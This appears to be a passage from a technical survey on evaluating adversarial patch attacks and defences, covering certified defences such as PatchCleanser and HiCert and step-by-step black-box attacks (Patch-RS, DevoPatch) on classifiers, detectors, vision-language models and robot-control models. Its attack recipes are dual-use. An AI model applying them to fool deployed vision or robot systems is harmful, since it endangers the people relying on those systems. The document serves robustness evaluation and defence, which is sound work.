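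This experiment shows that a gradient-free test can also be too weak. It does not compare gradients with queries, because both attacks on ABS were black-box. More queries do not always fix the problem. CornerSearch, a third black-box attack, had 50,000 queries per image, the same total as Sparse-RS with its restarts, and reached only 29%. The sample was only 100 digits, but the 24-point difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

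### The record of adaptive tests

A defence may pass all these checks and still fall to an attack that nobody has tried. Adaptive testing was already common when *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen defences. The share of new defences tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

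The paper chose the thirteen defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their failure rate can't be generalised to all defences. But it did not select them for being easy to break, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) repeated the exercise for language models and broke twelve defences, most of them with success rates above 90%.

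Running more attacks can never fully prove that a defense is robust, because a stronger attack might still succeed. A certificate removes that doubt for the images it covers.

### How PatchCleanser certifies an image

*PatchCleanser* relies on covering the patch without knowing where it is. Its set of masks must include at least one that completely hides the patch, wherever the attacker puts it. If the image is n pixels wide, the patch is at most p pixels wide and the defender can afford k mask positions per direction, the stride s between masks and the mask width m are

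$$s=\left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image with six positions per direction, s is 33 and m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, the last pixel the first mask covers, and one that starts at pixel 33 falls inside the second mask. Using the same six positions in the other direction gives 36 masks in total.

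The defence then classifies an image in two rounds:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks separately and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it notes the most common label and lists every mask that produced a different one.
3. For each listed mask, it leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the results. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
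4. If no listed mask passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier label most of the masked images "cat". One mask hides the patch and gives "dog", and another happens to give "fox". Adding any second mask to the "dog" image doesn't change the label, because the patch is already hidden. The "fox" image still shows part of the patch. When one of the second masks hides that part, the label changes, so the defence discards "fox".

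This works whenever the classifier f gives the clean image x its correct label y under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all } m_i,m_j$$

Each mask m equals 0 in the hidden area and 1 elsewhere, and the pairs include each mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to x, producing x′, and let m* be a mask that hides the patch. Applying m* to x and x′ gives identical images.

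The defence cannot return a wrong label in the first step, because m* alone gives y, so the labels cannot all agree on anything else. It cannot return one in the third step either. If some other mask gives a wrong label, adding m* hides the patch and leaves the clean image under two masks. That pair gives y, so the labels cannot all agree on the wrong one. If the most common label in the first round is wrong, m* is on the list, and every second mask added to it gives y. The defence then returns y in the third step and never reaches the fourth.

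The argument doesn't depend on the pixels in the patch, the attacker's gradients or the number of queries, so gradient masking is irrelevant. To certify a test image, the evaluator applies every pair of masks to the clean image and checks that the classifier still gives the correct label. With 36 masks there are 666 different combinations, and the image gets no certificate if any of them produces a wrong label.

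On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 62.1% of test images against a square covering 2% of the pixels. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. It certified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images against patches covering 2.4% of the area. The first certified patch defence, by Chiang and colleagues, had reached about 30%.

PatchCleanser's main disadvantage is that it is slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per ImageNet image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks reduced this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

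### What a certificate still assumes

The guarantee holds only if some mask can hide the whole patch, so the defender must set an upper limit on patch size. Setting the limit too high hardly affects accuracy on clean images, though it gradually lowers certified accuracy. If the limit is too low, the proof no longer applies. Large patches can be certified, but certified accuracy is lower. It was 46.1% for 64×64 patches and 20.5% for 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image.

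A limit on patch size in pixels does not correspond to a single sticker size, because the same sticker covers more pixels as the camera approaches. A sticker that casts a shadow or reflects light also changes pixels outside its outline, and the proof applies only if the masks cover those pixels too.

The patch's shape also matters. A strip one pixel high and 224 pixels wide covers less than 1% of the image, but no 64×64 mask can fully cover it. *PatchCleanser* handles every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels by using masks based on six shapes. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% for these rectangles, compared with 68.2% for squares.

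If an attacker uses two patches, a mask that hides one can leave the other visible. To restore the proof, the defender has to treat every pair of masks as a single mask, and so check combinations of four masks for each test image. Certified accuracy was 45.8% with two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% with one square patch of 2%.

A certificate also applies to a particular clean image whose correct label the evaluator knows. A certified accuracy of 62.1% estimates performance on similar new images, but does not identify which of them are safe. In use, images arrive without labels, and some may already contain a patch.

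Checking whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image cannot certify these incoming images when an attack succeeds, as *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows. If the clean image had a certificate, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. But the unmasked image has a wrong label, so the two disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for such an image, but the user gets no proof that it is correct.

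MRCert can certify some attacked images by checking up to four masks and treating clean and patched images differently. On ImageNet with 16×16 patches, which cover about 0.5% of the image, its certified accuracy on attacked images was 35.1%. The previous best method, PatchCURE, failed completely. The proof assumes that each incoming image is clean or contains a single patch within the size limit.

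### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods prove different things, so a higher percentage is not always a stronger result. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to return the correct label under attack, as PatchCleanser does, but uses only one round of masks. The masks are arranged so that each possible patch lies completely inside k of them. If the labels disagree, the defence looks for a label that appears exactly k times, since the model should predict the correct label under each of the k masks that hide the patch. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's, and the number of predictions grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

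Before relying on such a certificate, an evaluator should check that it rules out ties. The attacker may influence every prediction in which part of the patch remains visible, and could try to make a wrong label also appear exactly k times. The method also requires a known patch size and assumes a rectangular patch.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, prove the weaker guarantee that their method, HiCert, raises an alarm whenever a patch causes a wrong label. HiCert does not recover the correct label. It raises the alarm if any masked copy of the image gets a label different from the original or is classified with low confidence. It can therefore certify images even when some masked copies are misclassified, as long as those predictions have low confidence. Earlier detection methods such as PatchCensor and ViP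 required every masked copy to get the same label.

The table compares these guarantees on ImageNet. All figures are percentages, and false alarms are the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger the alarm.

| Method | Guarantee | Patch area | Certified accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Correct label | 2 | 62.1 | – |
| PatchCensor and ViP | Alarm if the label is wrong | 2 | 69.3 | 16.0 |
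| HiCert | Alarm if the label is wrong | 2 | 82.0 | 48.6 |
| MRCert | Correct label with a certificate, on attacked images | 0.5 | 35.1 | – |

HiCert's 82.0% is close to the underlying model's 82.5% accuracy on clean images, but HiCert raises an alarm on almost half of the clean images that the model classifies correctly. Only 42.4% of all test images are correctly classified, certified and free of alarms, compared with 69.3% under the older rule. An attacker may also be content to trigger alarms if nobody can respond to them. HiCert is therefore better suited to a checkpoint where staff can inspect doubtful cases than to a driverless vehicle.

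*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification from single-label classifiers to ones that list several objects in a picture. On MS-COCO photographs, its certified average precision was 41.8, or 44.9 when the proof took the patch's location into account. These figures combine precision and recall over several labels, so they are not comparable with the accuracies in the table.

### Why a benchmark score does not compare guarantees

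Zheng and colleagues included two certified detector defences, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, in a separate test. They used patches from a single attack, T-SEA, and limited the number of patches per scene. The table shows AP@0.5 on the detector YOLOv3 for four of the conditions.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 |
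| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 |

They conclude that empirical defences like NutNet and PAD outperform the certified ones. This is true for these patches, and it matters to a user who expects to face them. The certified defence ObjectSeeker scores about 18 points lower than NutNet in the one-patch test.

ObjectSeeker's 69.16 is its score under one attack, not its guaranteed performance. Like NutNet's 87.42, it is therefore an upper bound on worst-case performance. ObjectSeeker's proof also provides a lower bound, which the table leaves out. NutNet has no proof, so its worst-case score could be close to zero. The test can't show which of the two would do better against the strongest possible patch.

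To compare worst-case performance fairly, an evaluator would attack NutNet adaptively and calculate ObjectSeeker's certified performance for the same number and size of patches, using the same measure. If the attack pushed NutNet below ObjectSeeker's certified figure, ObjectSeeker would be better in the worst case. If NutNet stayed above it, the result would be inconclusive, because a stronger attack might still push NutNet below that figure.

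## Running black-box attacks: transferred patches and query-based search

Black-box attackers differ in how much access they have. Some cannot use the target at all while making the patch, so they make it on another model and hope it transfers. Others can send images to the target and read either a score for every class or only the final label. Each level of access needs its own algorithm, so an evaluator has to choose the level before a black-box test.

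### Transferring a patch from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and applies the resulting patch to the target. This works to the extent that both models rely on the same features, which is more likely if they have similar architectures or training data.

A patch made on one substitute often exploits quirks of that model alone. To avoid this, attackers can optimise the patch on an ensemble of K substitutes at once:

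$$\hat p = \arg\min_p\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\big[L_k(A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

L_k is the attacker's loss on substitute k, which is low when the patch fools that substitute. The rest of the formula is the same as for a universal patch. Each extra substitute adds computation, and all the substitutes may still differ from the target in the same way.

*T-SEA* (2023), a transfer attack on object detectors, imitates an ensemble with a single substitute model. During optimisation, the attacker varies the training images, randomly disturbs some of the model's internal layers and blanks out random parts of the patch. The disturbed model behaves like a slightly different one at each step, and the blanking stops the patch from depending on one small detail. The 2025 benchmark of detector defences used T-SEA as a white-box attack on the detectors, so readers cannot tell from the method's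 name alone whether a result is white-box or black-box.

Evaluators can also use ready-made patches instead of optimising their own. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ten, each optimised on an ensemble of three older classifiers to produce a particular label. It tested 127 models on ImageNet images with these patches added at random shifts and rotations. A test like this takes minutes and gives every model the same images. But the patches are fixed, so a model may do well only because it differs from the three classifiers used to make them.

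Croce and colleagues found that patches that work on one model can fail almost completely on another. They made universal 50×50 patches, about 5% of a 224×224 image, for ten target classes. Patches made on ResNet worked on 94.9% of new images with ResNet but only 3.3% with VGG. For patches made on VGG, the rate was 99.6% with VGG and 0.0% with ResNet. The high success rates on the substitute models show that the patches were strong and that the transfer failed. Without those rates, an evaluator could not tell whether the target was robust or the patch was badly made.

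### Searching with scores: Patch-RS

An attacker who can see scores can improve the patch on the target itself. Patch-RS, the patch version of the random search by Croce and colleagues, which also handles attacks on scattered pixels, is a good default because it is simple and has only one setting to tune. For an untargeted attack with a 20×20 patch and a budget of 10,000 queries, it works as follows:

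1. Start with a black patch and paint 1,000 squares of random size and position onto it. Each colour channel of a square is either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours.
2. Paste the patch onto the image, query the target and compute the loss.
3. Propose one change. Four times out of five, paint a randomly placed square inside the patch in one of the eight colours. The fifth time, leave the content alone and move the patch by a random distance in each direction.
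4. Query the target with the changed patch. Keep the change if the loss falls, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target gives a wrong label or the budget runs out.

The changes shrink over time. The painted squares are about 13 pixels wide at the start, 3 pixels after 500 queries and 1 pixel after 4,000. Late in the search, the attacker changes only one colour channel of one pixel at a time. The maximum distance the patch can move also falls steadily, from 168 pixels (three-quarters of the image's width) to zero. This lets the attacker try very different patches and positions early on and refine the best one later.

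For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin between the correct class y and its closest rival:

$$L = f_y(x') - \max_{r\neq y} f_r(x')$$

f_r is the target's score for class r. A negative margin means that another class has overtaken the correct one. Suppose the image shows a dog and the closest rival is always "wolf". The attacker tries three changes in a row:

| Patch | Dog | Wolf | Margin | Decision |
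|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current patch | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | – |
| First change | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Undo |
| Second change | 5.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 | Keep |
| Third change | 4.3 | 4.5 | −0.2 | Stop: the label is now "wolf" |

The first change lowers the "dog" score but lowers the "wolf" score more, so it takes the attacker further from a wrong label. The second raises both scores but narrows the gap between them. An attacker who looked only at the "dog" score would have kept the first change and rejected the second.

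Many systems return probabilities instead of raw scores. The attacker can still compute the margin, because the log-probabilities of two classes differ by the same amount as their raw scores. For targeted attacks, Patch-RS uses the cross-entropy loss of the target class, which falls as that class's probability rises.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The main alternative to random search is to estimate the gradient and then run a white-box attack with the estimate. The attacker draws a random direction s, queries the target slightly to either side of the current image, and computes

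$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\eta s)-L(x-\eta s)}{2\eta}\ s$$

where η is a small step. One direction gives a very noisy estimate, so the attacker adds up the estimates from several. A 20×20 colour patch has 1,200 values, and each direction yields a single number about all of them.

Croce and colleagues compared the two approaches on two undefended ImageNet classifiers. They ran LOAP with both true and estimated gradients. LOAP is a white-box attack that alternates gradient steps with small moves of the patch. They also ran TPA, which uses reinforcement learning to choose patches from a dictionary of textures. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries when untargeted and 50,000 when targeted. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

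| Attack | Access | VGG, untargeted, 20×20 | ResNet, untargeted, 20×20 | VGG, targeted, 40×40 | ResNet, targeted, 40×40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | Scores | 87.8 | 79.5 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| LOAP, estimated gradients | Scores | 55.1 | 40.6 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| TPA | Scores | 46.1 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| LOAP, true gradients | Gradients | 98.3 | 82.2 | 99.4 | 94.8 |

These results from 2020 are still a useful baseline. In the untargeted test on ResNet, Patch-RS came within 3 points of the white-box attack, LOAP, with a patch covering only 0.8% of the image. LOAP moves the patch just 5 pixels at a time, so it may have missed good positions further away, and a better white-box attack might widen this gap. In the targeted test on ResNet, Patch-RS was 39 points behind. A black-box test can therefore be nearly as severe as a white-box test when the attacker's goal is easy, but much weaker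 when the goal is hard.

Each step with estimated gradients used 11 queries, so the query budget for the untargeted attack allowed about 900 steps, close to the 1,000 in the white-box version. This suggests that most of the difference between the two versions of LOAP came from noise in the gradient estimates.

### Why "black-box" alone does not specify a test

Croce and colleagues also used random search to make targeted universal patches, which can be compared directly with the transferred patches above. In each round, the attacker pastes the patch onto 30 training images at random positions and adds up the losses. After every 10,000 rounds, the attacker replaces the images and positions so that the patch does not overfit to them. The table shows the percentage of new images on which 50×50 patches produced the chosen label.

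| How the attacker made the patch | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the other model, then transfer | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Queries, PGD with estimated gradients | 35.1 | 15.5 |
| Queries, Patch-RS | 70.8 | 30.4 |
| Queries, Square Attack updates | 72.9 | 29.6 |

The last row uses the same search but paints the squares according to Square Attack, an earlier method designed for norm-bounded noise.

These black-box attacks all have the same goal, patch size and targets, yet their results on VGG range from 3.3% to about 73%. A reader who saw only the first row could conclude that VGG is almost immune to black-box universal patches. The transfer attack used a single substitute, and an ensemble might have done better, but the label "black-box" also doesn't specify how many substitutes were used.

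A report's query budget should count every image that the target processes. Croce and colleagues describe their budget as 100,000 queries, but each round calls the model once for each of the 30 images, for a total of 3 million calls. An attacker who pays per image would have to pay for all of them.

Average query counts also depend on how evaluators treat failures. In the untargeted test on VGG, Patch-RS used 2,160 queries per image on average, but the median was only 429. Each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, so the failure rate of about 12% adds roughly 1,200 to the average. Leaving failures out would make the attack appear to need far fewer queries and would favour attacks that succeed only on easy images.

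### Searching with labels only

If the target returns only a label, Patch-RS loses the feedback that guides its search. Almost every small change leaves the label the same, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped.

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents DevoPatch, a method that starts with a patch that already works and shrinks it. The attacker copies a rectangle from a photograph that the target model assigns to another class and pastes it at the same place in the original image. DevoPatch does not optimise pixel values, so it searches for only four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners.

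1. Create ten large rectangles that all produce the desired label. Each has one corner in the top left of the image and the opposite corner in the bottom right.
2. Take the smallest rectangle, and add to its coordinates the difference between the coordinates of two other rectangles.
3. Add −1, 0 or 1 at random to each of the four numbers.
4. Query the target. If the label is still the desired one and the new rectangle is smaller than the largest of the ten, replace that one.
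5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and return the smallest rectangle.

For example, suppose the smallest rectangle has corners (40, 50) and (150, 160), which is 110×110 pixels or 24% of a 224×224 image. Two other rectangles have corners (42, 48) and (155, 158), and (38, 49) and (157, 161). Subtracting the second of these from the first gives (4, −1) and (−2, −3). Adding those differences to the smallest rectangle's corners gives (44, 49) and (148, 157), before the random adjustment. The new rectangle is 104×108 pixels, or 22% of the image, and a single query is enough to check whether it still works.

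Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on three classifiers: ResNet-152, a vision transformer (ViT-B) and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. They also gave Patch-RS the same label-only access and patches of almost the same average size, and supplied it with artificial scores computed from the label.

| Target | DevoPatch: success (%) | Patch area, untargeted / targeted (%) | Queries, untargeted / targeted | Patch-RS with labels: success, untargeted / targeted (%) |
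|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 10.0 / 23.8 | 1,350 / 1,262 | 55.4 / 0.1 |
| ViT-B | 100 | 13.8 / 26.0 | 1,314 / 1,257 | 42.1 / 0.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | 100 | 14.8 / 25.5 | 1,337 / 1,275 | 63.5 / 0.5 |

DevoPatch's 100% success rate means little by itself, because the attacker starts with a rectangle that works and has no limit on its size. The patch's area is more informative. Untargeted patches cover 10% to 15% of the image on average, compared with 0.8% for the patches Patch-RS found using the model's scores. To compare DevoPatch with an attack on fixed-size patches, an evaluator should count an attack as successful only if the rectangle shrank below the fixed size.

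With targeted patches, a quarter of the image comes from a real photograph of the target class and may show much of the object, so a classifier that names this object is not clearly wrong.

Pieces of real photographs transfer better than optimised patches. Chen and colleagues made targeted patches on ViT-B and applied them to ResNet-152. DevoPatch, which uses pieces of real photographs, succeeded on 18.2% of images. Patches made by the white-box method of Brown and colleagues, with the same sizes and positions, never succeeded. This is probably because any competent classifier can recognise an object from a picture of it.

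### Newer query attacks on classifiers and detectors

In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) reran Patch-RS on newer classifiers with 10,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates for patches covering 1% and 2% of the image, and the average number of queries for the 2% patches.

| Target | Success, 1% area | Success, 2% area | Average queries, 2% area |
|---|---|---|---|
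| ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 92.4 | 1,557 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.9 | 96.5 | 1,387 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.1 | 94.3 | 2,915 |
| DeiT-B | 83.1 | 95.6 | 3,607 |

The two transformers in the lower rows are no more robust than the convolutional networks at the full budget, but attacking them takes about twice as many queries. With a budget of 1,000 queries, they might well have looked more robust.

Recent attacks need fewer queries, partly because they allow more shapes. IMPACT, published in 2025, builds irregular patches from several pieces. The attack by Gupta and colleagues draws thin coloured strokes, typically 24 pixels long and 2 wide, anywhere in the image. It first adds strokes and then replaces them one at a time, keeping changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct class. In matched runs on ResNet-50, with patches or strokes covering about 2% of the image, the strokes succeeded on 98.4%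 of images, IMPACT on 95.8% and Patch-RS on 92.4%. IMPACT took 22.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 for Patch-RS and 0.2 for the strokes.

These figures don't show which attack searches best, because the attacks use different perturbation sets. Scattered strokes are not confined to one region as a patch is. The stroke attack also stops adding strokes when their average coverage across a batch of images reaches 2%, so coverage of a single image can exceed that limit.

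The difference matters for the paper's test of PatchGuard, a certified patch defence. The strokes succeeded on 55.2% of images, but this does not break PatchGuard's certificate, which covers a localised patch and not scattered strokes. Gupta and colleagues also give no result for the same network without PatchGuard, so the defence's effect is unclear.

Object detectors return a confidence for each box, which an attacker can use like class scores. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) search for a patch's position, content and size together. They pick a position, use random variations of the patch to estimate how to change its pixels, and enlarge the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if the confidence in the detector's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends below 0.10. The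 attack succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

Letting the patch grow made the attack more successful. On YOLOv5, success fell to 48.2% when the patch was fixed at 80 pixels wide. A fixed width of 160 pixels gave 71.1%, although that patch was larger than the adaptive one usually needed to be. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also consider placement important and guide it with features such as texture and distance to the object. But a simpler placement rule without these features did about as well on all three detectors (78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3%), so the features seem to add little.

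Attackers can also reduce the number of values they have to find. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for aerial and satellite images, uses several small squares, each a single colour, which are also easy to make and place in the real world.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in free text, so the attacker has no class scores and no fixed list of labels. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead score the model's answer by using a separate text encoder to measure how similar it is to a target text such as "Unknown".

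The HardPatch attack divides the image into 49 cells and blacks out each in turn to find the cells that most affect the model's answer. It then adds noise to the most important cell, tries 200 random variations and moves the noise towards those that bring the answer closer to the target text. If this is not enough, it continues with the next cell, up to four in total.

On four open models, the average similarity to "Unknown" rose from between 0.37 and 0.52 for clean images to between 0.80 and 0.88. When Ai and colleagues chose the cells at random, it reached only 0.67 to 0.74 on one of the datasets, so finding the important cells matters. These averages can't be read as success rates, because even clean images score well above zero and an average of 0.80 doesn't show how many answers changed to the target text.

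In most of the experiments, no pixel value may change by more than 16/255, so the attack is norm-bounded noise in up to four cells. A patch with unrestricted pixels could do more damage. The reported query count is also doubtful. The paper reports 150 queries in one comparison, but blacking out 49 cells and trying 200 variations once takes about 250. At the stated settings, with up to 100 rounds of variations per cell, an attack could take 80,000 queries.

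### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning a public model, which transfer attackers can use as a closely related substitute for the target.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenVLA-7B, a public vision-language-action model, as the substitute for making a universal patch, then applied the patch to models that other developers had fine-tuned from OpenVLA-7B. The patch shifts the substitute's visual features as far as possible, draws its attention to the patch and pulls the patch's meaning away from the instruction. In simulation, the patch cut one fine-tuned model's task success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%. For models fine-tuned separately on each group of tasks, the rate fell from 97% to 43.5%.

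The attack's effect depended heavily on the substitute's training data. The first results used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on one group of tasks from the same simulator. With a version trained on recordings of real robots instead, the two target models still succeeded at 40.25% and 61.5% of tasks. Lu and colleagues label these results "physical", but the label appears to refer to the training data, not a test on a real robot.

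The main comparison doesn't include a random patch, so some of the loss could come from having any patch in view. The first target still succeeded 69.25% of the time under one of the older attacks tested. If that attack's patch had the same size and position, having any patch in view probably explains no more than about 29 points of the 92-point drop.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less access, with no VLA and only the public vision-language model from which the target's developers started. They placed patches covering 5% of the image at random positions and used random noise of the same size as a control. The table gives average task success rates in percent.

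| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75 | 93.08 | 96.6 |
| Random noise | 48.98 | 67.55 | 94.6 |
| Optimised on the ancestor | 33.20 | 45.95 | 93.6 |

For OpenVLA, random noise alone accounts for about 20 of the 36 points lost. Optimising the patch adds about 16 points, a real effect but much smaller than the full drop from the clean score. On π0.5, the optimised patches did hardly any better than noise. Pang and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers changed more of the original model during training, and because its method of refining movements over several steps smooths out disturbances, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

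*VLA-Hijack* (2026) also makes its patch on one VLA and applies it to others. These models need to locate the robot's own arm in the image, and the patch exploits this by drawing their attention away from the arm to itself.

An attacker may also be able to query a robot's control model. One version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* sends images and instructions to the model and observes only the movements it predicts. This falls between access to scores and access to labels. The attacker sees no probabilities, but the predicted movement can shift gradually towards the one the attacker wants, which may guide the search better than a label that rarely changes.

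### Querying the whole defended system

When a system has a defence g in front of its model f, each query should pass through both, as f(g(x)). The attacker should receive exactly what a real user would see. If the system responds to suspicious images with an alarm, the attacker should receive the alarm but not the hidden scores behind it.

A black-box attack can also be naive. Ai and colleagues applied random rotation to images they had already generated and found that similarity to the target text fell only slightly. If the rotation had worked well, they would still have needed to repeat the search with it in place.

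Defences that remove patches can leave a score-based search without guidance. If the defence blacks out every conspicuous patch, all such patches at one position produce the same image and therefore the same score. Patch-RS may then use all its queries comparing patches that never reach the model. Its starting pattern of 1,000 brightly coloured squares is especially likely to cause this. An evaluator can instead start from a piece of another photograph, as DevoPatch does, or from a patch that transferred from a substitute model.

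Randomised defences give the same patch a different score on each query, so an attacker who keeps every apparent improvement will keep some patches that scored well by chance. Averaging ten queries per patch reduces this error, but a budget of 10,000 queries then covers only 1,000 patches.

### Choosing a budget and plotting success against queries

A success rate at a single query budget can hide how the attack was progressing. The evaluator should record how many queries the attack needs to first succeed on each image, then plot the share of images on which it has succeeded against the number of queries, with and without the defence. The plot also shows the success rate at every smaller budget without rerunning the attack.

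In published results for 2% patches on ResNet-50, doubling IMPACT's budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised its untargeted success rate only from 94.2% to 96.4%, but raised its targeted rate from 38.4% to 57.8%. The untargeted rate had nearly levelled off, so 10,000 queries were enough to judge that attack. The targeted rate was still rising steeply, so its value at 10,000 mostly reflects the query limit.

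If a defence only moves the curve to the right, attacks need more queries but still succeed. That may be worthwhile when queries are slow or cost money, but it does not raise worst-case accuracy. A curve that levels off at a low success rate is more encouraging, although the search may just be stuck. Monitoring for suspicious queries can also make query attacks harder, but it cannot detect a transfer attacker who never queries the target.

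### Varying the attacker's data and knowledge

An adaptive black-box attacker uses whatever they can learn about the defence without seeing its weights. They can send their own images to the defended system and train a substitute model on the labels it returns, so that the substitute imitates both the original model and its defence. They can then use the substitute to make patches.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against black-box attackers with different amounts of training data. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The study used norm-bounded noise on small images, so its numbers do not carry over to patches. The same method can be applied to patch defences, but few evaluations use it.

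*RobustBlack* (2024), which also concerns norm-bounded noise, was more favourable to defenders. It found that even advanced black-box attacks had little success against simple adversarially trained models on ImageNet. Attacks transferred better when the substitute's robustness matched the target's. An evaluator testing an adversarially trained patch defence should therefore include a substitute with similar training, because using only a standard classifier may make the defence look better than it is.

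The experiments of Pang and colleagues suggest first varying what the attacker knows about the target's ancestor model, because the choice of public model mattered far more than the choice of images. Patches optimised on images from the target's simulator left OpenVLA with 33.20% task success, and patches optimised on recordings of real robots left it with 32.90%. Patches from a model that shared only its language component with the true ancestor left it at 43.78%, and patches from a more distant model left it at 48.73%, the same as random noise.

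An evaluator can cover the main cases with a short series of tests, each of which gives the attacker something different to work with:

| What the attacker has | What the evaluator runs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task only | Ready-made patches, or patches made on unrelated models |
| The public model behind the target | Patches made on that model |
| The published description of the defence | Patches made on a substitute with a copy of the defence in front |
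| Labels from the defended system | Patches made on a substitute trained on those labels, and DevoPatch |
| Scores from the defended system | Patch-RS on the whole system, starting from the best patch so far |

Each row should use the same images, patch size and goal. Every comparison should also include a random patch of the same size, to show how much damage comes from covering part of the image.

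## Which setting best predicts attacks on deployed systems

The case for giving black-box tests the most weight has three premises. First, outside attackers rarely have a deployed model's weights. Second, they like patches because they can print one and put it in front of a camera without touching the system. Third, the risk to a system depends on the resources and access an attack requires, as well as on whether a successful patch exists. If these premises hold, few systems face the threat that white-box tests measure, so black-box tests are a better guide to attacks on deployed systems.

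People who disagree about this conclusion are often answering different questions. Some want to know how much harm attackers are likely to do to a system now, while others want a guarantee that no permitted patch can defeat it. Worst-case robust accuracy depends only on the system and the permitted patches and positions, not on what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge changes the chance of finding a successful patch, but not whether one exists. A failed black-box attack may therefore be good evidence about present risk but almost no evidence that the system can withstand every permitted patch.

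In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) similarly consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first.

### How often outsiders have the weights

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, the conditions for a white-box attack. About eight times as many, 34.6%, described a system where outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model, which leaves it open to black-box attacks.

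The survey probably undercounts both. It covered many industries and kinds of data, and a respondent whose camera system accepts no uploads may have answered that outsiders cannot submit inputs, even though anyone can hold a sticker up to the camera. It also counted employees and customers separately from outsiders, so the 4.1% excludes insiders and people who buy a device containing the model.

Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones. Only 7.7% of respondents said that their model was publicly available, but 48.1% fine-tuned a model from a third party. If that starting model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute. This worked well against some robot-control models but hardly at all against π0.5. Other developers do little to protect their weights. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning left their models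 completely unprotected.

In the survey, about 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. An attack that needs 10,000 queries per image would be possible against between 17% and 24% of the systems. A black-box test with that budget can therefore also overstate the attacker's access. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer attacks, which don't need responses from the target.

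### What printing changes

An attacker who prints a patch does not need to edit the image file, but can still use any method to make the patch. For example, they can download an open model, optimise a patch with its gradients and print the result. The use of printed patches is therefore a stronger reason to run physical tests than to run black-box tests.

Printing makes query attacks harder. To test a new version of a patch on a passing car, the attacker must print it, put it up and watch how the car reacts. Ten thousand attempts are infeasible unless the attacker owns the same car or camera and can show it images on a screen. For most physical attacks on other people's systems, the realistic options are a transferred patch or one made on an exact copy of the model.

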